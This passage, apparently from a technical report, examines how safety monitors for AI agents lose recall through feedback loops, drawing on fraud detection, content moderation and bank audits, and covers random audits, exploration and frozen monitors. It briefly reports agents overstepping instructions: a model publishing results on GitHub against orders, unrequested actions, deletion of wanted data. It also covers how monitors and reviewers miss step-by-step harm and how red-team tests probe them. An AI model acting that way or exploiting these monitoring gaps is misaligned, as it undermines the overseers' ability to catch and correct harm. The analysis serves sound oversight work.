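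People can also knowingly approve actions they never asked for. In Yan's study, 88% of those who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task. Many of them may have liked the idea. Approval also depended on the permission system. Users with standing rules approved 67% of the prompts for the same 7 unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything and 46% in the group where an AI model handled some actions automatically. The groups aren't strictly comparable, partly because people with standing rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Still, redesigning the prompts could change a company's labels even if the agent stayed the same. Refusals are just as ambiguous. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, probably more often because they want something different than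 because the plan is dangerous.

A sequence of actions can also cause harm when each action looks acceptable on its own. Suppose that 10,000 agent sessions read a customer database, 10,000 upload a file to an outside server, and 100 of these sessions do both. All 100 leak customer data, and the rest are harmless. A monitor that learns about each step separately would estimate a 1% risk for each, below the 2.4% cut-off from the earlier cost example. Users who approved both steps would have added two "benign" labels for every leak. Fraud investigators face a milder version of this problem, since they can usually identify a stolen card's payments one by one.

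Agents' victims may have less reason to report harm than cardholders do. When OpenAI's model published its results on GitHub against instructions, the company quickly closed the entry, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen it, and several used the method in their own submissions. The people outside OpenAI who noticed the release benefited from it, so they were unlikely to complain.

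Agent behaviour can also change more abruptly than card fraud. Card thieves adopt a new scheme at different times, so investigators have a chance to label early cases before it spreads. When a company replaces the model behind its agent, every user's agent can start behaving differently on the same day. Review decisions about the old model's actions may then be little help in judging the new model's. However, the company can stop its own model, as OpenAI could while it improved the monitor, whereas a bank has no such control over card thieves.

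The reviewer is increasingly an AI model. OpenAI's reviewer agent makes some decisions in place of the user, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present automated code review as a way to check AI-written code when there is too much for people to examine. An AI reviewer doesn't tire the way Anthropic's testers seem to have, but it can be inconsistent. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that Cursor's reviewer allowed six times out of ten and blocked the other four times, which they treated as a sign of unclear instructions. Consistent mistakes would be harder to find. If the monitor and the reviewer are similar models, they may overlook the same danger, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

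If developers also train the agent on these verdicts, it may adapt to what reviewers notice instead of becoming safer.

### What developers can do that banks cannot

In other respects, agent developers are better placed than fraud departments. A coding agent's session leaves a record of the user's requests, the agent's actions and the results. If developers keep this record, they can later label actions that no monitor flagged, with better knowledge. The record often contains the evidence needed to judge an action, such as what was in a file before the agent deleted it, whereas a bank's record of a 2-euro purchase doesn't show who was holding the card.

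Developers can also find out what a blocked action would have done. Pombal and colleagues described companies that treat every blocked account application as fraud. These companies never learn which of the blocked applicants were honest. Caper, the system presented in *Shall We Approve?*, avoids this problem for many shell commands. It saves a copy of the working environment, runs the command in isolation and reports the effects to the approver. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the saved copy.

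The researchers tested Caper on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but in one, the program that the command ran would delete or overwrite a protected file. An approver that saw only the request and the command could not have told the two apart. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, and blocked 1.0% of the safe ones. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, its rate of harmful outcomes was 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems.

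The researchers built the paired tasks themselves and ran each system only once per task. Their approach also depends on cutting off the network while the command runs, because restoring a saved copy can't undo a sent email or a published file. For actions inside the sandbox, though, a report of the effects would make a much better label than a user's click.

Synthetic tests are also easier to produce than real incidents are to collect. Anthropic could measure its classifier on 1,000 artificial leaks but had only 52 real dangerous actions. Whoever creates the tests knows the right answers, so they can count missed cases as misses instead of leaving them in the benign data. A bank can stage test transactions too, but it cannot easily reproduce the behavior of thousands of criminals and their customers.

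Still, none of these advantages is automatic. Somebody has to examine sessions that nobody flagged, and customers may not let a company read them. Replays start from situations that somebody has already recognised as a problem. Synthetic cases can also be easier than real ones. Anthropic's full classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks and 17% of the real dangerous actions, though the two sets contained different kinds of behaviour. OpenAI had evaluations in place before its long-running model reached any users, but the model still behaved in ways they didn't cover.

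## Estimating how much the monitor misses

When reviewers label only the cases the monitor flags, measured recall stays at 100% even if retraining halves the monitor's true recall. A dashboard based on these labels therefore can't show whether a feedback loop is causing the monitor to miss more harmful cases.

Facebook's figures on hate speech show a milder form of the problem. In the company's first reports, its own systems had found 23.6% of the removed hate speech before any user reported it. By 2021 the figure was over 97%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", because it is a share of removed posts, so posts that nobody found can't lower it. The company prefers to track prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, which it estimates by sampling.

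### A retraining trigger that relies on known cases

Operators can run into the same problem when they use accuracy to decide when to retrain. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a web attack classifier for Wazuh, an open-source platform for security logs. Analysts can add labelled events to a knowledge base or correct existing labels. Once a day, the system tests the classifier on the whole knowledge base. If accuracy, averaged over event classes, is below 90%, the system trains new models on the updated knowledge base.

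Suppose the classifier is 96% accurate on each of seven classes when a new kind of attack begins, and it labels every instance of the attack as normal. The average accuracy stays at 96%, however many attacks get through, until an analyst notices and adds a few examples under a new label. The average over eight classes then drops to 84%, and retraining starts. After retraining, the daily score is also likely to be too high, because the test then includes events that the new models learned from.

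Alboushy and colleagues tested retraining by training the classifier on three types of attack and then introducing three more. Its score (macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results) fell from 0.905 to 0.465. On a final test set with all six types, retraining on labelled events from both periods raised the score from 0.596 to 0.811. The researchers had launched the attacks themselves and labelled them by source address and time. In a real company, analysts would have to discover the new attacks before they could measure the drop in the score.

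For future work, Alboushy and colleagues suggest adding the classifier's confident predictions to the knowledge base automatically and sending only the uncertain ones to analysts. This would save analysts work, and they would see some of the attacks that the classifier had labelled "normal", namely those it labelled with low confidence. But if the classifier confidently labelled a new attack "normal", that label would enter the knowledge base as a correct answer. The next day's test would then score the classifier as correct when it repeated the mistake.

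### Falling precision when attackers leave

Precision can fall even when a monitor is working well. Yeh, Lee and Pan make this argument for the identity-verification company Persona in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*. In their example, a monitor catches 950 attacks and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 95%. Most attackers then give up, and the monitor catches only 40 attacks, while honest customers still set off 50 false alarms. Its precision is now 44%, and a manager who judged it by precision might withdraw it.

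The same figures would appear if the attackers had switched to a method the monitor misses. Yeh and colleagues recommend measuring recall on a curated collection of attacks, sorted by type, so the result doesn't depend on how many attackers turn up in a given month. They set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly rejects a fixed share of honest customers, such as 0.1%. The recommendation comes from a vendor arguing for its own method, and the collection covers only attacks that somebody has already identified. An operator would still need to test the monitor on attack types held out of its training to estimate recall on novel ones.

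### Random audits

To measure misses directly, an operator can have people carefully review a random sample of the cases that the monitor didn't flag. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that case $i$ enters the sample, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A harmful case that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 cases. The estimate is correct on average because each missed case has a chance $\pi_i$ of adding $1/\pi_i$ to the total, so it adds 1 on average.

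In an invented example, reviewers confirm 90 harmful actions among an agent monitor's alerts, and another 1,000,000 actions pass unflagged. The operator audits 10,000 of these at random and finds 2 harmful ones. Each counts for 100, so the estimate is 200 misses, and

$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{90}{90+200} \approx 31\%.$$

The dashboard would have shown 100%. But with only two findings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 722 misses, which puts recall between 79% and 11%.

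Finding nothing would not be proof of safety either. If a share $p$ of the unflagged actions is harmful, the chance of finding none in $n$ audits is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 audits, that is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 misses among the million actions. The operator could then be 95% confident only that recall was at least 23%.

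Recall estimates from small audits also tend to be too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on document searches, notes that the usual estimator of recall is biased, even though the estimated number of misses is correct on average. If the true number of misses in the example is 200, about one audit in seven will find no misses, giving a recall estimate of 100%. The estimates would average about 41% over many such audits, although true recall is 31%.

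A small audit would also be weak evidence of whether retraining had made the monitor worse. If misses doubled from 200 to 400, the audit would be expected to find four instead of two. But one audit in seven would find four or more if misses stayed at 200. If 20 of the 200 misses were of a novel kind, the audit would have an 18% chance of finding any of them.

In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which explains how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, Liu (2019) says an estimate needs about 100 findings of harm to be accurate to within 20%. At 2 findings per 10,000 audits, the agent operator would have to audit 500,000 actions, which would take more than 16,000 hours at two minutes each.

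Auditors' mistakes matter too, especially false alarms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe daily audits at Pinterest in which a language model labels the sampled content. If the true share of harmful cases is $\theta$, the auditor recognises a share $r$ of them, and the auditor wrongly condemns a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the measured share is

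$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

When 0.1% of cases are harmful and $f$ is also 0.1%, about half of the "harmful" findings are false. In the agent example, an auditor who wrongly labeled one in 10,000 harmless actions as harmful would add about 100 misses to the estimate. An operator who knows $r$ and $f$ can solve the equation for $\theta$. When there are few findings, having an expert check each one is easier. Pinterest does something similar with the findings that most affect an unexpected rise.

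The audit should also cover alerts that reviewers dismissed. Facebook (2019) explains that its prevalence measure includes content that nobody detected and content that its reviewers wrongly left up. Auditors also need to finish their reviews before making the estimate. Liu warns that if harmful videos take longer to verify, an estimate based only on completed reviews will be too low.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

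Auditors can find more of the harmful cases the monitor missed by concentrating on cases it almost flagged. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling, in which auditors sample some groups of cases more heavily than others, to make recall estimates less burdensome for online platforms. Auditors can correct for the uneven sampling by counting each harmful case they find as 1 divided by its chance of selection.

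Suppose that 150 of the 200 missed actions in the agent example are of familiar types and lie among the 10,000 actions just below the threshold. The other 50 are novel and lie among the remaining 990,000. The operator has time for 10,000 audits and can either spread them evenly or spend half of them near the threshold:

| | Even sampling | Half near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar misses found, on average | 1.5 | 75 |
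| Novel misses found, on average | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance of finding no novel miss | 61% | 78% |

Concentrating the audit near the threshold gives a much better estimate of the familiar misses, typically within about 25 of the true 150. But in 78% of such audits, the operator would find no novel misses and estimate the total at around 150. The estimator is still correct on average, because each novel miss found counts as 198. Even if the 5,000 cases audited far from the threshold included no misses, there could still be almost 600 in that region, but an operator who relied on a simple standard error would overlook this. Liu warns that such formulas understate the uncertainty where harmful cases are scarce, and that sampling those regions less makes this worse.

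Liu's recommended sampling method can push auditors further in this direction. For the most precise overall estimate, the sampling rate at each score should be proportional to the square root of the estimated share of harmful cases there. If the operator believes that 1 in 100 cases is harmful at one score and 1 in a million at another, auditors should sample the first group 100 times as densely. The operator has to estimate these shares from the monitor's scores or from past audits. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that classifiers for rare categories often give poorly calibrated probabilities. If past audits found nothing harmful at low scores, an operator might estimate the share there as zero and never sample those cases again.

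To prevent this, Liu suggests choosing a fixed part of the sample, usually between 10% and 50%, without regard to the scores. If that part is 20%, no finding can count for more than five times as much as it would in an evenly spread audit. Dobi and colleagues instead sample content in proportion to its views multiplied by its risk score, but add a small constant to every score so that each item has some chance of selection. Content without a score gets a typical one. Pinterest has run these audits daily for over a year, and the results correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so an operator who relied on such reports would get a different picture of what the monitor missed.

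The added constant keeps the estimate unbiased, but novel harm with a very low score would still rarely be sampled. When it was, that one case could account for much of the day's estimate.

### Below-threshold testing at U.S. Bank

Banks can check whether a threshold is too high with a simpler method called below-threshold testing, in which investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of raising an alert. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* show how informative these tests can be, and how a bank can ignore them.

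U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts from its money-laundering monitor because it had only about 30 investigators. Between 2004 and 2009, it cut the alerts from one of its main tools from 1,500 a month to 500. Every month, staff also tested a few cases that fell less than 10% short of the threshold. By October 2009 they had tested 47, and 17 of these (36%) led to a suspicious activity report. A memo to the chief compliance officer misstated this rate as 26%. In November 2011, the employee in charge of the tests said that the four rules tested had average reporting rates between 30% and 80% over the past year.

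Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but an employee had based this claim on a small sample in which fewer than half did.

The bank also had a suppression rule that stopped most of its other monitoring rules from raising a new alert on an account within 90 days of the previous alert, even if that alert had led to a report. A limited review of three monitoring rules in 2013 concluded that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. When the bank later re-examined past transactions, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on over $318 million of suspicious activity that the suppression had hidden.

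These tests measured how often investigators would have filed a report, not how often customers were laundering money. They also covered only cases that the monitor had scored just below the alert threshold. U.S. Bank let people without an account send money through Western Union at its branches, and those transfers never entered the monitor, so no below-threshold test could have found them. A later review of six months of these transfers uncovered more than $12 million in suspicious transactions.

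### Checking the reviewers

Estimates of recall also depend on how well reviewers recognise harmful cases. An operator can measure this by placing cases with known answers (seeded cases) among ordinary alerts without telling the reviewers. If reviewers dismiss 10 of 50 seeded harmful cases, their estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%.

At that rate, the 90 confirmed actions in the agent example imply that the monitor flagged about 112 harmful ones. If auditors are equally likely to overlook harm, the estimate of 200 unflagged harmful actions rises to 250. The two corrections cancel out, so recall is still 31%. But if the monitor misses mostly novel harm, and auditors recognise novel harm less often than familiar harm, recall is lower than the audit suggests.

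Anthropic's experiment was much like a seeded test because it hid one dangerous command among each paid tester's ordinary prompts. Pinterest applies the same idea to its AI labellers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how the company uses a "Golden Set" of cases labelled by policy experts to compare labellers and improve their instructions.

Hand-picked test cases may be easier or harder than real ones, so Dobi and colleagues also estimate the error rates on a random part of the daily sample. Seeding many harmful cases would also make harm less rare in the queue, which might make reviewers more alert than they are in normal work. Since somebody has to create or choose the seeds, they provide little information about harm that nobody has thought of.

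Double blind review needs no known answers. Two reviewers judge the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts or the monitor's scores, which prevents them from deferring to either. Suppose one reviewer confirms 30 harmful cases and the other confirms 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 60% of the first one's cases. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second probably found 60% of all harmful cases, so the total is about

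$$\frac{30\times 24}{18}=40.$$

Together the two reviewers found 36 of an estimated 40 cases, which leaves about 4 that both missed. But if the queue also contained 20 cases of a new scheme that neither reviewer recognised, their counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 40 instead of 60.

Overall agreement is even less informative when harm is rare, because two reviewers who dismissed every alert would agree perfectly. A second reviewer may also add little, as in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments on rare targets. Double review is more useful for settling borderline cases. For example, before Pinterest introduces a new prevalence measure, it compares the language model's results with the majority of three human labels.

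### How much audit evidence automation needs

An operator who knows how accurate its audits are still has to decide how many audits are enough. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies when a company may let a model approve payments without human review. The company limits the share of automatically approved payments that may be fraudulent. It audits payments at random and automates approval only while the audits indicate that fraud is within that limit.

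If the audits find no fraud, the minimum number for a limit $\alpha$ is

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\bigl(1-(\alpha-\rho)\bigr)}\right\rceil.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of wrongly authorising automation, and $\rho$ is an allowance for how much fraud may have increased since the audited payments were made. For a single check with $\delta=5\%$ and no allowance, a 2% limit requires 149 audits and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Deng's method tries up to 40 thresholds for automatic approval and repeats the check every period, so it needs stronger evidence to keep the overall chance of error at 5%. In the first period, the 2% limit would require 390 audits that find no fraud.

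Real audits find some fraud, which raises the number of audits needed. In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited payments were fraudulent, or 1.3%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the method allowed automatic approval. That day, the model approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to people. Auditors also checked 308 of the approved payments, so people reviewed 24.4% of the total.

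The audited payments in this example were 15 days old on average. If fraud among approved payments could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the allowance would be about 0.76 points. The upper bound would then be about 2.7%, and the method would no longer allow automatic approval at that threshold.

Deng tested the method on three public datasets, training the model on earlier transactions and testing it on later ones:

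| Dataset | Fraud limit for approved cases | Share audited | Handled automatically | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline, card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++, Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases handled automatically. These figures assume that fraud doesn't change. Labels arrive after three periods, where a period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and a longer time step for the Bitcoin transactions. The card-payment result depended heavily on which payments entered the audit. Over ten random draws, the share handled automatically ranged from about 33% to 96%.

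More auditing can reduce the total review work. In a separate comparison on the online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of cases when the audit rate was 5% and 23.2% when it was 10%. The extra evidence allowed more automation, which saved more work than the audits added. At an audit rate of 30%, that share rose to 37.6%.

The method automated far fewer cases when Deng allowed for changes in fraud. With an allowance of 2.5% of the limit per period, it automated 5.4% of cases in both payment datasets and 59.5% in the Bitcoin data. With an allowance of 10%, it automated nothing in these three datasets but 99.2% of cases in a fourth, made up of synthetic bank-account applications, although the prediction in the test plan was that automation would stop there too. Deng concludes that companies can't use a single cut-off everywhere and must justify the allowance for each application.

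Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee current safety without an assumption about how fast fraud can change. A scheme that starts today won't appear in audits of last week's payments. If the company sets its allowance for such change too low, the method can authorise automation when fraud is already above the limit.

The study simulated the random audits and the label delays because the public datasets don't include real audits or analysts' decisions. It therefore doesn't show how tired or mistaken auditors would affect the results. The limit applies to the share of approved payments that are fraudulent, not to recall, which is the share of fraud that the model catches. In the online-payment data, about 1.4% of automatically approved payments were fraudulent, which is below the 2% limit. But 3.7% of all payments in the test period were fraudulent, so the averages imply that the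 model approved roughly a third of the fraud.

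## Changing what is sampled, labelled and retrained

An audit can show that a monitor is missing more harm than before, but the next retraining will repeat the mistake unless the operator changes the data. The operator can change which cases people review, what they record about each case, and how retraining uses those records.

### Reserving reviews for exploration

An operator can use part of the review budget on cases the monitor wouldn't have flagged, chosen at random or because they look unusual or have the least certain scores. Revelas and colleagues propose a milder version, which draws cases in proportion to predicted risk. All these options leave fewer reviews for the riskiest alerts, so the operator gives up some detections now in the hope of making more later.

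Carcillo and colleagues tested the effect of reserving some checks for exploration, using 12 million card payments from 60 days. Investigators could check 100 payments a day, and 5 of those checks went to exploration. No form of exploration on its own beat the usual policy of checking the 100 riskiest payments. Choosing payments at random or because they looked unusual gave significantly worse results.

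The researchers blame the rarity of fraud and the small exploration budget, and a rough calculation supports them. Five checks a day for 60 days is 300 payments, which would contain 0.6 frauds on average if chosen at random, given the base rate of 0.2%. Fraud was only slightly more common among uncertain cases. About 0.35% of payments with scores near 0.5 were fraudulent, compared with 62% of those scoring above 0.99. Exploration therefore gave the classifier about one extra fraud to learn from in two months.

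Exploration has worked better in customs, where officers inspect more cases and fraud is more common. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used import records from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything, so the data include frauds that a selective system would have missed. The researchers simulated a system that inspected 10% of imports and retrained its model every week. One version inspected only the riskiest goods, while another chose a tenth of its inspections at random.

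In country T, the version with random inspections collected 57% of the extra duty that a perfect choice of goods would have brought in, compared with 16% for the version without them. The goods inspected at random would account for only about 1% of the revenue, so almost all of the gain came from better choices in the other inspections. In the other two countries, exploration raised the figure by only one or two percentage points. Using every inspection for exploration did worse than the mixture in all three countries.

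Country T had about 16,000 imports a week, 8% of them fraudulent. Choosing a tenth of the inspections at random would have uncovered about 13 frauds a week, which may explain much of the difference from the card study.

A follow-up, *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), added a fourth country and a method called ADAPT, which adjusts the share of exploration each week. ADAPT explores more when imports differ from those of recent weeks, and it favours shares that have worked well before. Each week gives a result only for the share ADAPT chose, so ADAPT divides that result by the probability of choosing that share, the same correction auditors use when they sample cases unevenly.

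The next table gives precision among inspected goods as a percentage of the best achievable figure:

| Country | No exploration, whole period | ADAPT, whole period | No exploration, last six months | ADAPT, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 14% | 35% | 10% | 39% |
| C | 28% | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| N | 79% | 77% | 87% | 86% |
| M | 65% | 59% | 96% | 87% |

By the last six months, the model without exploration did no better in country T than choosing goods at random. In countries M and N, where fraud changed little, exploration only reduced detections. Kim and colleagues had found small revenue gains from exploration in those two countries, but they used a different detector and, in country M, a higher inspection rate.

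In Country C, inspecting only the riskiest goods worked best until 2018, after which a strategy that chose 20% of inspections at random did better. Over the whole period, the strategy with random inspections had slightly lower precision (27% compared with 28%) but collected more revenue (28% of the maximum compared with 26%). Whether the random inspections were worthwhile therefore depends on whether the customs office wants to catch more frauds or collect more revenue.

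The closest evidence on novel behaviour comes from importers that hadn't appeared before. In country T, ADAPT collected 13.2% of the possible revenue from their fraud, compared with 1.1% without exploration. However, new importers may commit familiar types of fraud. The simulated officers also never misjudged an inspection. If human reviewers don't recognise a new scheme, showing them more examples of it will produce more "benign" labels.

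### The objection that reviewers should only look for fraud

In *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, Marfaing and Garcia (2018) argue that exploration serves the wrong goal. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts automated decisions about individuals, and they read it as requiring a person to verify a fraud before a company can punish the customer. Since the classifier never acts alone, they argue, its accuracy on unseen data doesn't matter in itself. They think the company should instead maximise the number of frauds its analysts find.

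The tests used three public datasets, only one of which contained card payments. Strategies designed to improve the classifier found fewer frauds than checking the cases most likely to be fraud. Exploring for the first 100 checks and then switching to the most likely cases didn't help later either.

The goal is reasonable, but these tests provide little evidence about changing fraud. The datasets were fixed, so a fraud that analysts passed over stayed available until they found it. In a live system, the money may be gone by then. A classifier that was never retrained did almost as well as one retrained after every check, which suggests there was little new to learn. In country T, always checking the most likely cases found less fraud over the years, so it failed by Marfaing and Garcia's own measure.

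Their argument also assumes that a person verifies every detection. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocks or allows most actions by itself, so its accuracy on cases nobody reviews directly affects safety.

### Recording more than one verdict

A reviewer who can only choose "harmful" or "benign" cannot record how uncertain they are. Suppose an investigator sees 100 similar alerts, thinks each has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, and closes them all because none has enough evidence. A monitor trained on those verdicts would learn that such alerts carry a 0% risk. If the investigator had recorded 30%, the monitor would have learned a risk well above the 2.4% cut-off from the earlier cost example.

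A fuller record for an agent's action might look like this invented one:

| Field | Example | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Probably harmless, 80% sure | The learner can treat the case as uncertain |
| Authorisation | User asked for the bug fix, not for the upload | An approval doesn't become a "harmless" label |
| Reason | Destination belongs to the user's company | The operator can correct related cases if this proves false |
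| Evidence seen | Command only, not the file's contents | The operator can send weak verdicts for a second review |
| Selection | Random audit, 2% chance | The operator can weight the label correctly |
| Policy version | September 2026 | The operator can find labels made under an old standard |

The authorisation field can also record what an approval covered. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, distinguishes in its instructions to monitors between approving a goal and approving every choice the agent makes in pursuing it. For example, an agent told to tidy up old sessions may choose to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

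Extra fields take time to fill in, and tired reviewers may leave the default values in place. The probabilities they state may also be wrong. An operator could fill in the selection, policy and evidence fields automatically and ask for a full explanation only in audits or close cases. The operator would also need to check written reasons, because the security staff whom Moosmann and colleagues tested usually reached the right verdict but rarely justified it correctly.

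### Leaving unreviewed cases unlabelled

An operator should record an unflagged case as "not reviewed" instead of "benign". In the two-type model, leaving these cases out of the training data kept recall on the novel scheme at 80%, provided the missed cases resembled the flagged ones.

However, a monitor also needs to learn what ordinary traffic looks like. Carcillo and colleagues added 1,000 random unchecked payments a day to the training data, labelled as genuine, and alert precision improved by about 6%. Duplicating payments already known to be genuine brought no similar gain, so the variety of the added payments seems to have mattered. Adding about 2% of the day's payments worked best, and adding many more reduced precision. Discarding the alerts that investigators had dismissed also made the classifier worse, much as it did at the Norwegian bank DNB.

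These findings suggest a compromise in which the operator keeps unreviewed cases stored as "not reviewed" but treats a small random sample of them as provisionally benign in each training run. At a base rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 payments contains about two frauds. In the first round of the two-type model, the monitor misses 60 novel cases. Labelling all of them benign adds 60 wrong labels, whereas sampling one in 200 adds 0.3 on average.

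A few wrong labels for a new scheme can matter if the monitor has no correct ones for it. Carcillo and colleagues didn't measure the effect on new schemes separately, so results on those schemes may have worsened even though precision rose overall.

### Giving reviewers better evidence

Much of the work of reviewing a long agent session is finding the evidence. Sun and colleagues developed a program that groups each request with the agent's actions and response, links related tasks, and keeps references to the original record.

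Eight language models acted as monitors in tests of the organised record. One set of tests used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models received only the part of the session before the objection and had to identify the decision the user should have checked. The organised record helped most models find the relevant evidence, but the tests didn't measure whether people reached better verdicts.

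A smaller test used 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without. With the organised record, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group, up from 46%, and 16% of the second, down from 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group and 84% of the second, so it barely distinguished them. Even GLM-5.3's improved rates would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if such decisions were rare. If one session in 100 contained one, only about one alert in 30 would be correct.

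Sun and colleagues also ran five research tasks with and without a review tool built on this method. In one task, a coding agent chose a model because its accuracy had risen from 71.7% to 75%. With the tool, the agent traced the training data and found that 8 of the 80 extra examples came from altered copies of the validation data, which made the comparison invalid. A person who saw only the two scores would probably have approved the choice. Each task ran once with the tool and once without it, so these cases don't show how often better evidence helps.

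Like Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions, these sessions include only problems that somebody noticed, so a monitor tuned on them might still miss harm that users tend to overlook.

### Weighting the audit labels

Random audits can supply training labels as well as estimates of recall. Zadrozny's method weights each label by the inverse of the case's chance of review, so an alert that people always review counts once and a case from a 2% random audit counts fifty times.

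The invented two-type model shows how much this can matter. For the novel scheme, reviewers confirm half of the harmful alerts, and the next monitor flags 1.6 times as many cases as have harmful labels. Now suppose that auditors also check 2% of unflagged cases and recognise 90% of the harmful ones. If each audit label has weight $w$, recall becomes

$$r_{t+1}=\min\bigl(1,\;1.6\,[\,0.5\,r_t+0.02\times 0.9\,w\,(1-r_t)\,]\bigr).$$

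| Retraining rounds | No audit | Audit labels count once | Audit labels count fifty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 32% | 34% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 29% | 80% |
| 5 | 13% | 20% | 90% |
| Long run | 0% | 13% | 88% |

The few audit findings need weights to make up for the many missed cases that still count as benign, but the results then depend on very few cases. In the first round, the audit confirms about one novel case on average, and a third of such rounds confirm none. One finding counts as 50 cases and pushes recall to 100%. Recall then falls by a fifth each round until the next finding. These random swings lower average recall over many rounds from 88% to about 77%.

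An auditor's false alarm also counts fifty times. Capping each weight at 10 would reduce the swings, but recall in the averaged model would settle at about 59%. Auditing dismissed alerts as well as unflagged cases would help more, because it would correct some of the reviewers' mistakes.

A random audit can require more checks than investigators can make. With 185,000 card payments a day, auditing 2% would take about 3,700 checks, but the usual limit is 100. If investigators made 25 random checks a day instead, each label would have to be weighted to represent about 7,400 payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also found that weighting lowered alert precision, although they reweighted investigators' alerts and had no random audit.

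### Adding harmful examples made on purpose

An operator can add harmful examples from outside the review queue, such as staged fraud or red-team attacks like those Apollo Research made on Claude Code's classifier.

In the two-type model, adding 5 realistic examples of the novel scheme each round would hold recall at 40%, and adding 10 would eventually raise it to 80%. Producing that many would take a team far less work than finding them by auditing thousands of cases, but someone has to know or guess what the scheme looks like. If the examples contain an artificial clue, such as the same test account each time, the monitor may learn the clue instead of the attack. The operator also has to leave some types of attack out of the training data, because examples used for training can't test how the monitor handles novel behaviour.

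### Running detectors that reviewers can't retrain

An operator can run a separate detector for unusual behaviour and keep review decisions from changing it. Reviewers could then dismiss its alerts repeatedly without making it less likely to raise similar ones. They could group duplicate alerts, but they couldn't write a rule that hid a whole type of alert.

The main problem with detectors that use no labels is the number of false alerts. Carcillo and colleagues tried six, and all did very poorly at finding card fraud. CrowdStrike had better results when it combined unusualness with risk factors chosen by investigators. A detector without labels therefore needs a fixed daily limit on alerts, and reviewers may still learn to distrust it if nearly all its alerts are false.

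Such detectors can also miss a change. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes that changes in the relation between cases and their labels can hardly be detected without labels. For example, if thieves start making 2-euro purchases that look like everyone else's, nothing about the payments is unusual.

Another safeguard is to keep an earlier version of the monitor running without updates. Reviewers can then check a sample of the cases that it flags and the new version doesn't, since retraining may have taught the new version to miss cases it should flag. In the two-type model, suppose the original monitor keeps flagging 40% of novel cases, including all those that later versions flag. If reviewers check its alerts too, the retrained monitor's recall settles at 32% instead of falling to zero, and the two together still flag 40%.

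A frozen monitor can also help explain a fall in alerts. If both versions flag fewer cases, the traffic has probably changed. If only the retrained one does, the update is the likelier cause. But the frozen version brings back the false alerts the operator wanted to remove, and it becomes outdated. In Canale's malware experiment, running both versions would have covered the retrained classifier's loss in February but produced more false alerts.

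### Testing each monitor before release

An operator can refuse to release a retrained monitor unless it does at least as well as the old one on attack types held out from training, both on each type and overall. New suppression rules and changes to the monitor's instructions should have to pass the same test, because either can hide an attack without changing the monitor's weights.

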